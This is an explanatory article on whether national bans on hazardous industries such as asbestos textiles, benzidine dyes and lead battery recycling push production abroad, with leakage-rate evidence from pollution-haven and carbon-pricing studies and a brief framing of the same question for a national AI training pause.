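# Offshoring of hazardous industries after national bans, and whether an AI pause would have the same effect

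## What can happen abroad when one country bans a hazard

Offshoring of hazardous industry is the shift of dangerous or polluting production from countries with strict safety rules to countries with weaker ones. It became a public controversy in the 1970s, when the United States and several European countries began to enforce limits on toxic dust and fumes in workplaces and on pollution outside them. If a ban merely sends the danger abroad, it moves the harm from people living near the old factory to people living near the new one. Proposals for one country to pause the development of advanced artificial intelligence face a similar objection, that the work might simply carry on elsewhere. This could happen in several different ways, which the history of the older industries helps to distinguish.

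Barry Castleman, an American environmental engineer, gave an early and much starker version of the worry. Castleman (1978), in *Industries Export Hazards*, warned that new US pollution and workplace laws might set off a "wholesale exodus in major industries". He reasoned largely that many of the dirtiest American plants were too old for exhaust fans to make them safe, so their owners would have to rebuild anyway and could do so in another country. Runaway factories were already familiar within the United States, but the threat to leave the country was new in the 1970s. Castleman (2016), in *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, recalled that when New York brought in a workers' compensation law in 1935, companies threatened to leave for other states and won a weaker law.

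Castleman's *The Double Standard in Industrial Hazards* (1984) reports that in 1931 a British committee on asbestos dust, on which the country's three largest asbestos companies each had a seat, worried that dust rules would damage the industry unless other countries adopted the same ones. In 1965 Imperial Chemical Industries closed a British plant that made alpha-naphthylamine, a dye ingredient, after more or less conceding that even a well-designed plant could not protect its workers from bladder cancer. Britain's imports of the chemical then rose, and Dr Robert Case and the medical journal *The Lancet* attacked the double standard of buying a chemical that Britain would not make itself. Castleman called such cases "hazard export", a fairly narrow term for a dangerous process that a company sets up in one country to supply customers in another, where the law would not allow the process.

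Multinational Monitor (1980), the magazine that had printed Castleman's warning, described the export of hazardous work as a massive problem. Cohen (1984), in *H.J. Leonard, Are Environmental Regulations Driving U.S. Industry Overseas?*, recounts that economists led by Ingo Walter had predicted in the late 1970s that multinationals would shift polluting work to poorer countries, and that opponents of regulation cited the prediction as a reason to relax American rules. For a while, campaigners who wanted more control over corporations were citing much the same forecast.

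### Four outcomes abroad, and a fifth possibility

Talk of "exporting hazards" runs together events that have different causes. It helps to give them separate names.

- *Relocation*: the regulated firm moves its own production to another country. The mining company Asarco put money into an arsenic-producing smelter in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, rather than bring its nineteenth-century plant in Tacoma, Washington, up to new US standards, according to Cultural Survival's *Poisons and Peripheral People*.
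- *Replacement*: the regulated firm stops or shrinks, and other producers abroad take over its business. Allied Chemical gave up making benzidine dyes in the United States in 1976, and producers in Romania, Poland and India picked up the trade.
- *Redirected sales*: the firm keeps producing but turns its marketing and exports to countries with weaker rules. Velsicol Chemical made the insecticide leptophos in Texas and sold it only abroad.
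- *Lagging use*: other countries go on using a product, as they did before, after the first countries have given it up. Switzerland abandoned beta-naphthylamine, another dye ingredient that causes bladder cancer, in 1938; forty years later Indian factories were still making dyes from it, although Indian law forbade its manufacture and import.

Finally, the activity may just shrink. When the United States and other countries banned sprayed asbestos insulation, manufacturers replaced it with calcium silicate and vermiculite, which left much less reason to make it anywhere.

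One ban can produce several of these outcomes at once, but they call for different remedies. If a firm relocates, its home government can still regulate the parent company. If the firm quits and unrelated companies take over, the home government has no one left to regulate. This happened with asbestos. Castleman wrote in 2016 that the people running the industry were those who had stayed in, or moved in, as the multinationals left. If a country just keeps using a product it has always used, the foreign ban did not cause the deaths that continue there. Those deaths are a reason to want more countries to adopt the ban, but a poor argument against having passed it.

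### Rules on making and rules on selling

The outcome abroad depends partly on what the law forbids. A *process rule*, such as a limit on factory dust, governs how or where people make something. A *product rule*, such as a limit on pesticide residues in food, governs what anyone may sell or use in a country, wherever the maker is. The legal scholar Richard Stewart based an analysis of trade and regulation on this distinction, and much of that analysis also applies to outright bans.

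A process rule raises the cost of making a good at home but not the cost of making the same good abroad. Customers usually cannot tell the two apart, and the foreign one is now cheaper. The home producer can pay for the controls and earn less, lose customers to foreign rivals, or move production abroad and ship the goods back. Moving is profitable whenever the savings on safety equipment, running costs and legal liability exceed the extra cost of transport. Cultural Survival described the United States in the 1970s as not wanting the processes but still wanting the products.

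A government acting alone has trouble closing this gap. Stewart (1993), in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness*, pointed out that import bans or special duties based on how a good was made abroad were probably illegal under the trade law of the time. In 1991, a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had ruled against a US ban on tuna from Mexican boats whose fishing methods killed too many dolphins. Even a lawful import barrier would not help domestic producers compete in other countries' markets or stop a multinational from moving its plants.

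Governments have since become bolder about restricting imports based on how they are made. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, describes measures that ban a product, or admit it only if its maker meets the importing country's own process requirement. IISD's *PPMs Are Back* reports a new generation of such measures, and describes challenges that Indonesia and Malaysia have brought against European Union policies of this kind at the World Trade Organization. If such a measure survives legal challenge and inspectors can enforce it, a firm that wants to sell back into the country it left loses most of the benefit of moving.

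A product rule works differently because it closes the home market to every seller. Moving to Mexico would not let a firm keep selling the product to its old customers. But the firm still has its factory, trained staff and brand, and its only remaining customers are foreign, so it has a reason to sell more abroad. An ordinary product rule does not prevent this. Stopping exports takes a separate law, and governments have been reluctant to keep one. For example, President Carter signed an order on exports of banned or significantly restricted substances on 15 January 1981, and *Executive Order 12290* (Reagan, 1981) revoked it thirty-three days later.

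Benzidine dyes illustrate the two kinds of rule with a single product. Britain banned the manufacture of benzidine and related chemicals in 1967 but kept importing dyes made from benzidine abroad. In the United States, Allied Chemical, which had made three-quarters of domestic benzidine dyes, stopped once it became clear that the government would expect manufacturers to keep their workers under medical surveillance for life. Imports of three dyes that Allied had made promptly rose fivefold, according to Cultural Survival. At that point the danger seemed to lie in making the dyes, so importing them looked like a solution. Then researchers found that the dyes themselves caused cancer, and imports plunged in 1977. Castleman noted only that the two events coincided, and the United States had not banned the dyes. Still, one would expect demand for imports to fall once buyers no longer thought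 the product itself was safe.

### How much of the danger moves

Climate economists have a simple measure for this. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for asbestos, dye or anything else that people can count:

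$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\text{increase abroad caused by the rule}}{\text{reduction at home caused by the rule}}$$

In a hypothetical case, a country restricts a hazardous product and its output falls from 100 tonnes a year to 20, while the rule causes foreign output to rise by 24 tonnes. The leakage rate is the foreign increase divided by the domestic reduction, here 24/80, or 30%. World output is still 56 tonnes a year lower than it would have been without the rule. At a leakage rate of 100%, all the lost production would move abroad and world output would not fall. Above 100%, world output would rise, as the IPCC notes for greenhouse gases.

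The ratio is measured in tonnes, which works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. The harm from a tonne of factory output, however, depends on working conditions. Cultural Survival reported that dyes from poorer countries contained 500 parts per million of leftover benzidine, against 2 in American dyes, which suggests far dirtier working conditions. Suppose that each foreign tonne in the example injures three times as many people as a home tonne did. The 24 extra tonnes then do as much harm as 72 home tonnes, and 90% of the safety gain is lost even though only 30% of the output has moved abroad. If foreign production is more than about three and a third times as dangerous, the rule makes the world less safe overall.

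The main difficulty in measuring leakage is working out which changes the rule caused. Suppose foreign output in the example rose by 60 tonnes, but 36 of those would have come anyway because cities abroad were growing and needed roofs and pipes. Counting all 60 would give a leakage rate of 75%, but the rule caused only 24, so the true rate is 30%. If home output would also have fallen to 70 tonnes anyway for other reasons, the rule removed only 50 tonnes, and the leakage rate is 24/50, or 48%. Both parts of the fraction require a guess about what would have happened without the rule. Peters (2008), in *Reassessing Carbon Leakage*, used a thought experiment about a carbon tax to argue that nobody can physically measure leakage, because that would require knowing every other country's emissions in a world without the tax. Researchers can only estimate it, with economic models or by comparing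 industries that a rule affects heavily with industries that it barely affects.

H. Jeffrey Leonard of the Conservation Foundation, an American research group, made an early attempt at such a comparison in the 1984 book that Cohen reviewed. Leonard reasoned that if regulation were driving factories out, the most polluting industries should be investing abroad faster than manufacturing in general. Overall they were not, although mineral processing was an exception. Cohen objected that Leonard had not looked at actual relocations or firms' reasons for them, and that listing other possible causes for the mineral exception did not rule out regulation. Both criticisms are fair. A broad average can also hide changes in a small industry, since the whole benzidine trade could leave a country and barely change the figures for "chemicals". Leonard did concede that production of some pesticides and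 dyes was moving overseas.

Castleman, who had warned of a "wholesale exodus", later reached a similar view. In 2016 he wrote that most new industry in the developing world had been the ordinary global expansion of business, and that major runaway shifts occurred in relatively few cases, among them asbestos textiles, benzidine dyes and arsenic recovery. A new asbestos plant in a fast-growing country may be a disaster for its workers, but it counts against a ban elsewhere only if it would not have been built without the ban.

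Peters's 2008 paper proposes a broader, "weak" definition of leakage that includes all emissions from goods which poorer countries make for richer ones, whatever the cause. It argues that these emissions do the same harm to the atmosphere when the cause is ordinary trade. This is a sensible measure of who consumes what, but it can't be used to predict what a government's own ban will do. The narrower definition is the right one for that purpose.

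Leakage can also be negative, meaning that a rule at home reduces the hazard abroad as well. If foreign output in the example fell by 8 tonnes because of the rule, the rate would be −8/80, or −10%. The best-known way this happens is through a substitute. A rule creates a market for the safer material, manufacturers learn to make it cheaply, and foreign buyers switch even though no law requires it. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes the same process for clean technology and collects modelling studies with leakage rates from about −8% to 90%.

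In the theoretical model in *Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014), a carbon tax leads the taxed sector to replace carbon with clean inputs such as labour and capital. This draws those inputs away from the untaxed sector, which shrinks.

Rules can also spread from one country to another. Exporters dislike making a different version for every country, so they have reason to favour common product standards, and a strict country can keep out goods that fall short. Holzinger and Knill (2004) write that a race to the top is more likely than a race to the bottom for product standards. Rules on how goods are made don't create the same incentive, since a country with lax factories may welcome the business they bring.

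However, when rich countries stop buying a substance, its price may fall, and countries that still allow it may buy more than they otherwise would. The IPCC describes this effect for oil and gas. In that case, lagging use includes some leakage, but only the extra purchases belong in the fraction. Cheap foreign production can also slow the search for substitutes, because the hazardous good stays on sale at a price that doesn't cover the cost of injuries. Castleman called this a subsidy from unprotected workers and communities to the producers.

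### The terms needed for artificial intelligence

Developers make modern AI models through a *training run*, a very large computation that feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The processing power for this, called *compute*, comes from specialised chips in data centres. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists growth in compute among the main drivers of recent progress, alongside better algorithms and larger datasets. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. An *AI pause* here means a legally required halt or delay in training or further developing frontier models. Staff at the leading companies have asked for less than this. Their July 2026 statement sought American government help in building the tools to slow development if it ever becomes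 necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A halt to training is a process rule, meaning that it governs how models are made. Unless the pausing country also restricts which models people may use, a company abroad could train a new one and sell access to it there.

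## How often factories move to escape regulation

Economists have studied whether factories move to escape regulation since the 1980s, and for a long time they found almost no evidence that they do. With better data and methods, they have since found an effect that is usually modest but occasionally large. Some of the remaining disagreement arises because two different claims have nearly the same name.

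The *pollution haven effect* is a shift of polluting production or trade to countries with weaker rules, caused by tighter rules elsewhere. The *pollution haven hypothesis* is the stronger claim that weak rules decide where dirty industry goes, so that dirty factories gather in the least regulated countries as trade gets cheaper. Suppose a new rule adds 2% to the cost of making paper in a heavily forested country. A few barely profitable mills may lose orders to foreign ones, which is a pollution haven effect. But the country still has its trees, and it will probably go on exporting paper to countries with hardly any rules. For the hypothesis to hold, the cost of regulation would have to outweigh wages, raw materials, transport and every other factor in choosing a site.

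The evidence now supports the effect much more strongly than the hypothesis. The effect is also more useful for predicting what a new ban will cause abroad.

### Battery recycling after the 2009 lead limit

*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, studies the best-documented case of a rich country's rule pushing polluting work into a poorer country. The work was the recycling of lead-acid batteries, the kind that starts most cars. It releases a lot of lead, which can harm almost every organ and is worst for young children and fetuses. Battery recycling is also a big business and supplied about 90% of the refined lead that the United States produced in 2009.

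In January 2009 the US cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. The three economists checked each step by which the American rule could have affected Mexican babies, using a different comparison group for each step.

The rule reduced lead in the air around American lead-emitting plants that had been over the new limit, most of them battery recyclers. Plants that already met the limit served as the comparison, since the rule changed little for them. Relative to those plants, lead in the air around the plants over the limit fell by 0.242 micrograms from an average of 0.549, a drop of 44%.

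The drop came partly from cleaner plants and, apparently, partly from less recycling. US output of lead from old batteries fell 13% between 2007 and 2014, and only ten of the fifteen recycling plants running in 2007 were still open at the end of 2014. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then rose fourfold between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test dated the change in trend to between May and August 2009, a few months after the new limit took effect. Exports of other products from the same broad metals sector did not rise in the same way.

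For Mexico, Tanaka and colleagues used the country's economic censuses, which record each industry's value added (roughly, its sales minus the cost of the materials it buys).

| Growth in value added in Mexico | 2003–2008 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery recyclers | 62.2% | 243.2% |
| Other industries in the same metals sector | 77.5% | −2.2% |

Before the American rule, battery recycling in Mexico was growing slightly more slowly than related metalworking industries. Afterwards, it more than tripled while they shrank slightly. Neither a general boom in Mexican metalworking nor an existing trend can explain this difference.

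Finally, the economists measured the effect on health through birthweight, which responds quickly to pollution and which hospitals record well. They compared mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with mothers living two to four miles away who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year. Near the plants, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points, from 9.5% before the change. Nearly all of the harm fell on mothers who used Ministry of Health hospitals, which mainly serve poorer families outside the social security system. Among them, the share rose by 4.8 points from 12.8%, and the average baby was 38.5 grams lighter. The economists found no clear effect in private hospitals or other public hospitals.

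These effects are large for a pollution study. Janet Currie and colleagues had earlier found that the opening of an industrial plant of any kind in the United States raised the rate of low birthweight within a mile by only 0.2 percentage points. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the difference to how much lead the Mexican plants emit and how vulnerable the mothers were. This is plausible, but they could not check it directly because nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City during those years.

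The researchers also did not estimate how much American babies gained, so the study cannot show whether the rule did more harm than good across the two countries. It tracks batteries and plants rather than owners. Some of the growth in Mexico may have come from firms with American plants moving work there (Johnson Controls, a large American maker of car parts, had built a Mexican recycling plant in about 2004), and some from unrelated companies replacing American production. Without yearly tonnages for Mexico, it is also impossible to calculate a proper leakage rate. Still, the study is strong evidence that one country's safety rule can move a hazardous industry across a border and hurt people there.

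The costs behind this shift seem to have been quite small. Tanaka and colleagues cite an engineering estimate that meeting the new limit would cost fourteen American plants a total of $9.6 million a year. That is under $700,000 a plant, or roughly $9 per tonne of lead produced by American recyclers. Older plants probably faced much higher costs than the average, and counties that broke the new limit also came under stricter regulation more generally. Even so, it seems that a rule doesn't have to be ruinously expensive to move an industry if moving is cheap enough.

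The case was also unusual because Mexico was the only poorer country that could lawfully take the batteries. The United States had not ratified the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste, and had agreements to export such waste only to Canada and Mexico. Having only one such destination made the displacement much easier to see than if the batteries had been spread across thirty countries.

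### How typical the battery case is

Tanaka and colleagues offered their study as a counterexample to the prevailing view that tighter rules and cheaper trade have not driven polluters to developing countries. They quote the World Bank's *World Development Report* for 2020, which raised that possibility and then added, "But this has not happened." The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the World Bank was writing about large movements across whole economies, while battery recycling is a single industry with fifteen American plants. The battery study is still strong evidence against assuming that displacement is harmless where it happens.

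Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 to see whether they expanded abroad in response to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which tightened the rules at home. Under the law, the federal government lists the counties whose air breaches national limits each year. Polluting plants in those counties have to fit expensive controls, while existing plants of the same kind in cleaner counties are nearly exempt. Two firms in the same industry can therefore face quite different rules in the same year because of where their plants are, so Hanna tested whether firms with more plants under strict rules expanded more abroad.

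Regulation led the multinationals to raise their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The shift was small, equal to about 0.6% of multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries, according to Hanna's 2006 draft. The extra investment also did not go disproportionately to developing countries. This fits poorly with the pollution haven hypothesis, which predicts that companies will favour countries with weak rules.

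Hanna's figure probably understates how much production would move abroad under a national ban. A firm under pressure in one American county could move to a cleaner county instead of going abroad, but a national ban would remove that option. Hanna also measured only what firms built or bought for themselves, so the figure leaves out production that other companies abroad took over.

Trade figures do capture replacement, and they also suggest a modest effect. An OECD working paper, *Do environmental policies affect global value chains?*, compares the exports of rich countries and large emerging economies in the 1990s and 2000s with the strictness of their environmental policies. Stricter policy was associated with weaker exports from dirty industries and stronger exports from clean ones. Some displacement therefore occurred, but these changes offset each other, so stricter policy made no significant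 difference to a country's overall manufacturing trade. The effect of environmental policy was notably smaller than that of trade liberalisation.

Saleem and Gozgor (2025), in *Pollution havens or competitive advantage?*, used detailed trade data for individual industries to test whether the gap in environmental rules between South Asia and rich countries explained the growth of some of South Asia's more polluting exports. They rejected the pollution haven hypothesis. Trade between the two should be a good place to find pollution havens, because the gap in rules is wide and long-standing and enforcement in South Asia is weaker. In February 2026 they wrote in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the apparent pattern weakened under more rigorous tests, and that other forces, such as changing demand and the region's growing industrial skill, explained at least as much of the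 change. They did not claim that pollution havens never occur.

Research on emissions inside companies has found more movement. Ben-David, Kleimeier and Viehs (2018), in *Exporting Pollution*, used data on where multinationals emit carbon dioxide and found that those based in countries with strict environmental policies polluted in countries with weaker ones. Stricter policies at home drove most of this, rather than leniency abroad, which again favours the effect over the hypothesis. But the extra emissions abroad offset only part of the reduction at home, according to *Exporting pollution*, a summary of the same research in Economic Policy.

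### Why older studies found nothing

Many early studies reported that pollution rules had no effect on trade, which is odd for rules that raise costs. A few even found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, showed how the usual methods could hide a real effect. They used data on US trade with Mexico and Canada from 1977 to 1986, when the average American industry's spending on pollution control roughly doubled as a share of its value added.

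The simplest method is to compare industries at one point in time and check whether those with high pollution costs face more imports. Taken at face value, the results for the United States suggest that weak regulation repels dirty industry. The twenty American industries with the lowest pollution costs had higher net imports (imports minus exports) from Mexico than the twenty with the highest. The dirty goods came from Canada, a rich country with strict rules of its own.

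The more likely explanation is the two countries' resources rather than their regulation. Mexico had cheap labour, which suits fairly clean work such as assembly, while Canada had timber and ore, which suit dirty work such as pulp and metals. To remove the effect of these lasting differences, Levinson and Taylor used the same trade data to compare each industry with itself over time. The relationship between pollution costs and net imports from Mexico then changed from negative to positive. A 1% rise in an industry's pollution costs was associated with a 0.2% rise in net imports from Mexico and a 0.4% rise in those from Canada.

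A less obvious distortion arises because statistics group together businesses that pollute very different amounts, and the dirtiest are the most likely to leave. Imagine an industry with two equal halves, one spending 1% of its value added on pollution control and the other 5%, for an average of 3%. A new rule doubles both figures, to 2% and 10%, so the average would rise to 6% if both halves stayed. The more of the dirty half that closes, the further the average falls below 6%. If all of it closes and imports replace it, the official figures show the industry's pollution costs falling from 3% to 2% while imports soar. A researcher who took those figures at face value would conclude that cheaper regulation brings in more imports.

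Researchers usually can't observe changes in foreign rules, which can mislead them in the same direction. If Mexico tightens its rules, some dirty production that would otherwise have left the United States stays. Measured American pollution costs then rise and imports fall, even though American rules haven't changed.

To avoid both problems, Levinson and Taylor needed a measure of regulatory pressure that did not depend on what happened to the industry itself. American states set many of their own environmental rules, and these tend to reflect how polluted and how rich the states are. The economists therefore predicted each industry's costs from local incomes and the pollution produced by *other* industries in the states where it was located in 1977. Using these predictions instead of the reported costs raised the estimates to 0.4% for Mexico and 0.6% for Canada.

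The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful because the method assumes that no single industry is big enough to sway a state's environmental policy, and because the predictors failed a standard statistical test of whether they were all valid. The direction of the result is less doubtful because it stayed the same under several changes to the predictors, although the estimate for Mexico ranged from about half to about twice the main one.

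For the average industry, rising pollution costs accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade with the two countries over the decade. In an earlier version of the work, Levinson and Taylor attributed more than half of the growth in trade for the twenty hardest-hit industries to regulation, but they later cautioned that an estimate based on average industries may not be accurate for extreme ones. If the estimate is even roughly right, regulation can have a small effect on average and still have a large effect on a few industries.

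### What carbon pricing has added

Research on climate policy has produced by far the most estimates of leakage rates. Most come from computer models of emissions trading systems, in which a government caps the total emissions of a group of firms and lets them buy and sell permits. Chen and colleagues, whose range of −8% to 90% appeared in the previous section, found a mean of 27% across 25 modelling studies.

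The mean is a poor forecast for any particular scheme because the models differ so much in what they cover and assume. For every additional 10 percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covered, the modelled leakage rate was almost 5 points lower, presumably because firms and customers had fewer places left to go. Leakage also depends heavily on which countries join. In one model that the review describes, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts, because China was the main place that energy-intensive production would otherwise have gone.

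Measures aimed directly at leakage also helped. Charging importers for the carbon in their goods, or subsidising domestic output, lowered the modelled leakage rate by about 9 percentage points, but neither eliminated leakage. Surprisingly, the level of the carbon price made almost no difference to the rate across the models.

Chen and colleagues also gathered studies of what happened after real schemes began, and these are less tidy:

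- **Trade in goods.** Pooled together, the studies found no significant effect. Most of them covered the early years of the European scheme, when the industries most at risk received generous free permits.
- **Electricity.** When schemes in California and the north-eastern United States put a price on emissions from power plants, some generation shifted to neighbouring states outside the schemes. Coal-fired output there rose by a small but statistically significant amount. The change in other generation was larger on average and much less certain.
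- **Transfers within a company.** Some firms under China's regional trial schemes moved emissions to sister companies that the schemes did not cover. A study of multinationals under the European scheme found no significant sign of this. Around Tokyo, companies cut emissions at uncovered sites too, which is negative leakage.
- **Investment.** Here the pooled effect was clear and positive. Firms under the Chinese and European schemes put more of their new investment elsewhere, and the shift was stronger in industries that trade a lot or need less capital. It happened in China even though permits there averaged only about $5 a tonne.

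Because vulnerable industries received free permits, the goods result shows only that a rule with large exemptions caused little measurable displacement. An outright ban would have no such exemptions. The findings on investment also suggest that relocation may not show up in trade for years, since a company that has already paid for a plant may keep it running and build its next one abroad. Many of the models leave this out because they assume that capital cannot cross borders.

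### What makes an industry mobile

These results make more sense once industries are sorted by how easily they can move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier did this in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* for 382 American manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992. On average, a 20% rise in an industry's environmental costs was associated with less than a 1% rise in net imports. They then scored each industry on its shipping costs, its plant costs, and how much its firms gain from being near one another. Trade responded to environmental costs eight times as strongly in the most mobile industries as in the least mobile.

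They also expected the most polluting industries to be the most sensitive to regulation, since those would save the most by leaving. If anything, the opposite was true, apparently because dirty industries are generally hard to move. Cement, for example, is heavy, cheap for its weight, and made in very expensive plants. Most industries with a strong reason to leave can't easily do so, and for most of the others, pollution control costs too little to be worth moving to avoid. The average effect of regulation on relocation across all industries is therefore bound to look small.

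Battery recycling is an exception to this pattern, and one of the industries where researchers are most likely to find relocation. Reprocessed metals other than iron and steel, the group that includes recycled lead, had the lowest transport costs of any group that Ederington and colleagues ranked. They were also one of only nine groups whose pollution costs rose by more than 2 percentage points of value added in Levinson and Taylor's data. Tanaka and colleagues suggested that their industry might be unusual in combining high pollution control costs with easily transported materials.

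Four traits seem to matter most.

Relocation is easier when goods are cheap to ship relative to their value, as used batteries and refined lead are and cement is not. Electricity is even easier to move where transmission lines exist, which helps explain why power generation is one of the few sectors where carbon leakage appears soon after an emissions scheme starts.

Industries with *little fixed capital* can move more easily. A firm with an expensive plant has to pay for another one before it can leave, and it will hesitate if it thinks the foreign country may soon pass the same rule. Of the three traits that Ederington and colleagues scored, only plant cost remained statistically significant when they tested all three together. This cost matters less if someone abroad already has a plant. The Mexican census recorded eleven battery recyclers in 2008, before the American limit changed, so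 exporters did not have to wait for anyone to build an industry.

A firm that moves usually wants to keep its old customers, so moving is more attractive when the home market stays open to imports. Hanna found that firms responded more strongly to regulation in industries where imports already met a large share of American demand. In those industries, foreign supply routes existed and buyers were used to them. The American lead limit applied to the production process rather than the product, so American buyers could still get their lead from Mexican plants.

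A factory can escape regulation by moving only if the host country has weaker rules and lets the work in. Ederington and colleagues found that American environmental costs raised net imports from countries outside the OECD, most of them poorer, but not from fellow members, whose standards were closer to American ones. For battery recycling, Mexico was next door, could legally import the waste, and allowed ten times as much lead in the air. A host can also tighten its rules later. After several reports and newspaper articles about the dangers of battery recycling, Mexico proposed new rules for its lead recyclers in April 2014. They took effect in January 2015, six years after the American limit.

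## Asbestos: who made and used it after rich countries stopped

Castleman wrote in 1978 that no industry showed a stronger pattern of moving to escape regulation than asbestos. Asbestos is the commercial name for six fibrous minerals that resist heat and chemicals and are strong enough to weave into cloth or reinforce cement. Breathing the dust can cause lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the linings around the lungs and abdomen) and asbestosis, which is scarring of the lungs. The cancers take 10 to 40 years to appear, which helps explain why researchers did not firmly establish the link with lung cancer until around 1960, when the industry was more than a century old. Use in most rich countries began to fall in the 1970s.

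Whether the asbestos industry then moved to poorer countries depends on which part you consider. Yarn mills can move abroad fairly easily, but mines can't. Most asbestos goes into cement roofing and pipes, which countries tend to make for their own construction.

### Textile mills on the Mexican border

The American Asbestos Textile Corporation, or Amatex, of Norristown, Pennsylvania, opened a plant in 1969 in Agua Prieta, across the border from Arizona. In 1973 it closed a six-year-old yarn mill in Milford Square, Pennsylvania. A year later it opened a second Mexican plant, in Ciudad Juárez, across the border from El Paso. By 1975 the two Mexican plants were sending about 900 tonnes of asbestos textiles a year to the United States, roughly a quarter of the country's asbestos textile imports.

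Amatex clearly built these plants to supply Americans. In *AMATEX in Juarez*, a June 1978 report in the Texas Observer, Sweeney wrote that the fibre came from Canada and that Castleman had pointed out there was no market for asbestos cloth in the deserts of northern Mexico. As late as 1967, Mexico had sold no asbestos textiles to the United States.

A reporter who visited Agua Prieta in 1977 saw asbestos waste clinging to the fence and strewn across a dirt road that children took to school. In Juárez, a worker told a television crew that the dustiest parts of the plant had no dust controls. American law required Amatex to measure dust in its US plants at least twice a year, but nobody measured it in Juárez. Mexico had no specific limit for asbestos, and the first fine for failing to provide warning posters and protective equipment was at most about $45.

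Before 1970, more than 99% of American asbestos textile imports came from Canada, Europe and Japan. Those countries kept sending about 1,400 tonnes a year until 1976, while imports from Mexico, Taiwan and Brazil rose from almost nothing to about 2,000 tonnes, or 60% of the total. Amatex accounted for much of the Mexican trade. Some of the rest may have come from unrelated foreign producers that won American customers.

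It is less clear that regulation caused all this. The federal workplace safety law dates from 1970, and in June 1972 the government set a limit of 5 million fibres per cubic metre of air, which was to fall to 2 million in July 1976. The Agua Prieta plant was already running in 1969, so these rules can't explain why it opened. Wages are a more likely reason. Sweeney thought cheap labour might be the border's main attraction for American manufacturers, and Amatex paid its Juárez workers $1.04 an hour before deductions.

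The later moves fit the regulatory explanation better. Amatex closed the Pennsylvania mill and opened the Juárez plant soon after the 1972 limit, when every manufacturer knew a stricter one was coming. Even so, the company closed its newest American mill and kept a dilapidated factory in New Hampshire, where inspectors had recorded up to 20 million fibres per cubic metre. That factory did not meet the limit until 1977. If dust control had been the only consideration, the company would probably have closed the old factory first. Regulation probably sped up a move that low wages had already started.

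Asbestos textiles were among the few true runaway shifts that Castleman later recognised, but they were a small part of the industry. Textiles accounted for about 2% of the asbestos used in the United States between 1965 and 2003, according to *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003*, a survey for the US Geological Survey (USGS) (Virta, 2006). Asbestos cement used about two-thirds of the world's supply in 1980. Cement sheet is heavy, cheap, and simple to make with little capital, so there was much less reason to produce it in Mexico and truck it to the United States.

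### Mines, and the search for new customers

When demand for a mineral falls, some mines close and others may gain their customers. *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) reports that 20 countries mined asbestos in 1980 and six did in 2013. Only Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still mine it.

These four gained a larger share of a much smaller industry. Canada mined 1.32 million tonnes in 1980 and about 0.2 million in 2003. South Africa's output fell from 278,000 tonnes to 6,000, and Italy and Australia stopped mining asbestos. Among the main producers, only China and Brazil mined more in 2003 than in 1980, and their combined increase of about 124,000 tonnes was roughly a ninth of Canada's decline. Russia and Kazakhstan's joint share of world output rose from about 43% to 55%, although they mined far less.

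Canada is the best example of redirected sales. It never used much asbestos itself, normally around 45,000 tonnes a year between 1940 and 1970 and much less after the 1980s. In 2001 it used fewer than 5,000 tonnes and exported about 273,000. Its main customer had been the United States, which took 78% of Canadian output in 1950, 37% in 1970 and about 2% in 2003. As American and European demand fell, Canadian producers sold more of their fibre in Asia, and by 2003 their largest customers were India, Thailand and South Korea.

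Canada kept selling asbestos abroad after it had nearly stopped using this carcinogen at home, which is hard for a rich country to defend. But the new customers replaced only a small part of the lost business. Canadian exports fell 90%, from a peak of 1.69 million tonnes in 1973 to about 175,000 in 2003, and the last two mines closed in 2011.

Brazil's mining company made a similar switch in much less time. Between 2000 and 2003, Brazilian use fell by about 94,000 tonnes and exports rose by 81,000. Canada's exports fell by 140,000 tonnes over the same three years, so some of Brazil's export growth probably came from buyers changing supplier rather than from asbestos use moving abroad.

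In 2017 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and it upheld the ruling in February 2023. The company kept mining for export under a law of the state of Goiás. It reported export sales of 166,890 tonnes in 2024, according to Flanagan's February 2026 USGS summary, *Asbestos*. In August 2024 Goiás passed a law giving the company five years to stop, but the five years begin only when the company and the state agree on a plan to close the mine. They had not agreed on one by the end of September 2025.

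India banned asbestos mining more than a decade ago but still imported 1,987,636 tonnes of the fibre between 2020 and 2025, about 331,000 a year, according to Kazan-Allen in *The Death Throes of the Asbestos Industry*. Because the ban covered mining and not use, it protected Indian miners but let builders keep buying asbestos mined abroad.

### How the multinationals left

In the 1970s, many of the asbestos companies in poorer countries were subsidiaries or customers of global corporations. None of those corporations is still in the asbestos business. Castleman identified the French group Saint-Gobain as the last to leave. In 1999 it decided to sell its Brazilian mine and convert its cement plant there to other fibres.

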